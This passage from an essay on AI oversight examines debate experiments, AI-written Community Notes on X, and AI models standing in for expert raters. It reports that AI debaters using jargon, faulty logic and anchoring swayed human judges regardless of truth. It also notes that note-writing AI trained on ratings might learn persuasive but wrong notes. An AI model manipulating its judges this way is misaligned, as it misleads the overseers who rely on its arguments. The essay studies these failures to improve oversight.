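The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the judges in that group happened to start at only 41% accuracy. Their accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debates had only led them to guess at random. Judging from the percentages, there were 92 judges, too few to distinguish 57.6% from chance. Accuracy reached 61.3% in a larger pool that also included judges who later discussed the debates in groups, so the debates probably helped somewhat. The group discussions did not improve accuracy further.

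Confidence predicted accuracy better here than on Koriat's misleading questions. Judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the pool. A developer could accept the confident judges' verdicts and send the rest to experts, although a quarter of those accepted would still be wrong.

AI judges were sometimes less accurate after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Accuracy fell from 72% to 48% for Gemma-3-4B, a small model, and rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2. A company that replaced its human judges with a weaker AI model could lose accuracy by adding debates.

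In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can win a debate. They had AI debaters argue over who was guilty in four detective stories that the 369 judges had not read. In most debates, one side used a technique meant to exploit a weakness in human judgment, such as technical jargon, faulty logic, extra length or an early claim that anchors the reader. The researchers had that side accuse the culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

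The techniques moved verdicts toward the side using them by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. Only 30% of judges could say which side had used a technique. Of those judges, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the others.

Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But training a debater to win would also select for whatever persuades judges. They also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order was fixed within each story, so this compares two stories with two others, and the gap may exist because some mysteries were harder.

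Among judges who gave explanations, those who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Telling judges to look for such evidence might help, though the researchers didn't test this. In a debate about medicines, the equivalent evidence would be a passage in a drug leaflet that the judge can open and read.

Debate may also become less reliable as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 research on four oversight games, in which the overseer succeeded less often as the system it was checking became stronger. Debate had the highest success rate of the four for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system.

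### AI systems that write crowd notes

X uses AI assistance on a large scale to write notes. Approved AI systems have proposed notes alongside volunteers since September 2025, but human ratings and the bridging algorithm still decide which ones appear.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, published in June 2026 by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers the first seven months. It found that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of all notes.

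| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown on X | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated helpful, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Median time from writing to verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Ratings used per note shown | 304 | 908 |

R Street Institute calls this an advantage in quality, but these figures measure raters' approval, and no expert checked the notes for accuracy.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared ratings of 1,614 notes their own AI writer published over three months with ratings of 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about ten points higher on a 100-point scale. The advantage was smaller among raters further from the center, especially on the right. Across topics, the advantage was among the largest for posts about health and medicine.

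Raters praised AI notes more often than human notes for good sources and unbiased language, which laypeople can judge to some extent. They marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often (24.0% and 22.6% of the less favorable ratings). Raters' comments therefore give little sign that the AI notes were more accurate, but lay ratings are a poor way to measure accuracy. The AI notes may have been more accurate, since AI models given volunteers' sources wrote health notes that matched those sources more often than the volunteers' notes did.

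In both studies, raters called AI notes unnecessary more often than human notes, frequently because the AI writer had corrected a joke or an opinion. Raters could easily see this weakness. R Street Institute estimates that volunteers spent 6,900 hours rating AI notes as not needed.

### More notes, the same raters

Raters' time was already scarce before AI systems began writing notes. Laprevotte cites a finding by De and colleagues that X showed no note on 91% of posts with at least one proposed note. Li, De and colleagues (2025), who include members of the Community Notes team, warned in their design proposal *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that AI writers could overload raters, and that AI systems trained to get high ratings might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong.

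The team has since built its own AI writer to use ratings sparingly. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the system wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using 22% of all ratings. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. R Street Institute's figures suggest that the time saved comes before rating begins, since AI notes then took about as long as human ones to get a verdict.

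The number of notes X showed each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers joined. Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as adding to human work. But if their system's 52% share of the notes shown held until September, all other writers together had about 11% fewer notes shown per day than before. That would be a loss if the people who stopped writing included pharmacists with knowledge the system lacks.

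R Street Institute identifies 7,040 AI notes that too few people had reviewed and projects that about 6,200 of them would be shown with enough ratings. This is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that these notes would be rated helpful as often as notes that had already reached a verdict. A note can get plenty of ratings and still fall between the thresholds for "helpful" and "not helpful." Laprevotte estimated that only about a third of a broader set of unpublished notes would be shown.

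More ratings would do little to help notes that lay raters misjudge. Suppose the AI system, rather than the pharmacist, writes the lithium note. Its version may be clearer and link directly to the drug's leaflet, which could persuade some raters who would have dismissed the pharmacist's. Reading the note gives raters the missing fact, but they would still have trouble telling it from an equally polished note that was wrong. If most of them found it alarmist, X wouldn't show it.

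Raters' mistakes can also affect which notes the system writes and keeps. Miller and colleagues describe the steps:

1. A post usually becomes available to AI writers only after at least one user has asked for a note or shown doubt in some other way, for example by asking X's chatbot Grok whether it is true.
2. A model trained on past results predicts whether the post will get a helpful note. In the largest feed, it passes 17% of posts.
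3. AI models draft notes. One of them has had extra training on what people found helpful.
4. Another model rejects drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve.
5. After the system submits a note, a further model watches the ratings and can delete the note after as few as three.

The lithium post might never get past the first step, because its readers see no reason to ask for a note. If someone did ask, the later steps would favor notes similar to those raters had approved before. If the first few raters called the lithium note alarmist, the system might delete it before a pharmacist saw it. The deleted note would also count against the AI writer's record, and X lets AI writers with better records submit more notes. This is a sensible way to save volunteers' time when they can judge the notes, but otherwise it teaches AI writers to avoid subjects that raters misunderstand.

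Li and colleagues suggest helping raters directly by having one AI system criticize a note while another defends it. This would give X's raters the knowledge they lack when they judge a note. But they would have to read more for each note, and the detective experiment suggests that style could influence their verdicts.

### AI in the expert's place

A platform could skip lay raters and have an AI system judge the work in place of an expert. When scoring emotional support, AI judges agreed with trained raters more closely than laypeople did. The evidence from technical fields is less consistent.

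In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), Tseng, Chen and colleagues gave six models 1,000 labeling tasks from finance, law and biomedicine, along with the written guidelines that experts had used. Four standard models, including GPT-4o, chose the experts' label 64% to 69% of the time on average. On one set of legal tasks, their agreement with the experts was only 43% to 47%. Two models designed to reason at length before answering did slightly better, but the difference was rarely statistically significant.

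*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reported a more favorable result with newer models. Four models and a panel of experts assessed 24 research papers on whether a virus related to one found in mice causes breast cancer. Three experts assessed each paper. The researchers measured how much the experts agreed with each other, then added a model as a fourth rater to see whether agreement fell. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano did not significantly change agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered it, mainly because they too readily accepted evidence that the virus causes cancer.

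Better models probably explain part of the difference between the two studies, but the cancer study also set an easier standard. Tseng and colleagues required the exact label that experts had agreed on, and didn't report how often a single expert would have chosen it. In the cancer study, a model only had to agree with the experts about as much as they agreed with each other. With three experts and a model, only three of the six pairs of raters include the model, so the average shows only half of any drop in agreement. The study also covered just 24 papers on one subject, so a modest gap could easily go unnoticed.

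Developers have since released stronger models than those in either study, and AI is now likely to be right about lithium and ibuprofen. The omissions and errors in the cancer study are a more lasting concern. The models were weakest at judging research methods and finding contradictions within a paper. They often left out the same points, such as whether the sample was large enough, so asking a second model would often not have exposed the omission. Their written answers were also more alike than the experts' were.

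### When the assistant has the same blind spot

Shared omissions matter most when one AI system checks another. Let *s* be the share of a chatbot's dangerous errors that the assistant can't recognize because it has the same gap in its knowledge. Let *m* be the share of the other dangerous errors that it misses. The total share it misses is

$$s + (1-s)\,m$$

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 medical answers, 50 of them dangerous, and lay raters rely on an AI assistant to catch the dangerous ones. If the assistant misses 10% of errors and shares none of the chatbot's gaps in knowledge, five dangerous answers get through. If it shares the gaps behind 60% of the dangerous answers, it misses those 30 and 10% of the other 20, so 32 get through. The raters would not be able to tell the two cases apart.

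An AI assistant that helps non-experts check a chatbot's answers should be tested on errors that experts have found in those answers. If pharmacists instead write 100 dangerous answers for the test and the assistant catches 90, the 10% miss rate could understate how many of the chatbot's real errors it would miss. Those errors come disproportionately from gaps in the chatbot's knowledge, and an assistant built on the same model probably has the same gaps.

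Debate has the same weakness when one model argues both sides, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. The debater assigned to argue that the lithium advice is dangerous would look for reasons, but it couldn't mention an interaction that was missing from both its training and its sources.

If Grok were wrong about a drug, the same error could appear in a note on X, in users' checks of the post and in some of the votes on the note. Grok models draft the team's notes, and a customized Grok model helps decide which drafts to submit. Users ask Grok whether posts are true, and some raters may do the same before they vote. Human note writers sometimes rely on it too, and 2.6% of the human notes that Li and Bakker studied linked to it.

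Using models from different developers should help, though perhaps only a little. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false beliefs and had them discuss debates in panels. When all three judges on a panel were the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. In mixed panels, they gave up a correct answer 19% of the time and a wrong one 26% of the time, and the contrast was clearer with seven judges. But the models in Kohli's panel came from seven developers and still shared many errors.

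A random audit by experts can reveal what the assistant misses, just as it can reveal what lay raters miss. In the example with 32 missed dangers, if we ignore false alarms, a pharmacist would find about one dangerous answer in every 31 they read.
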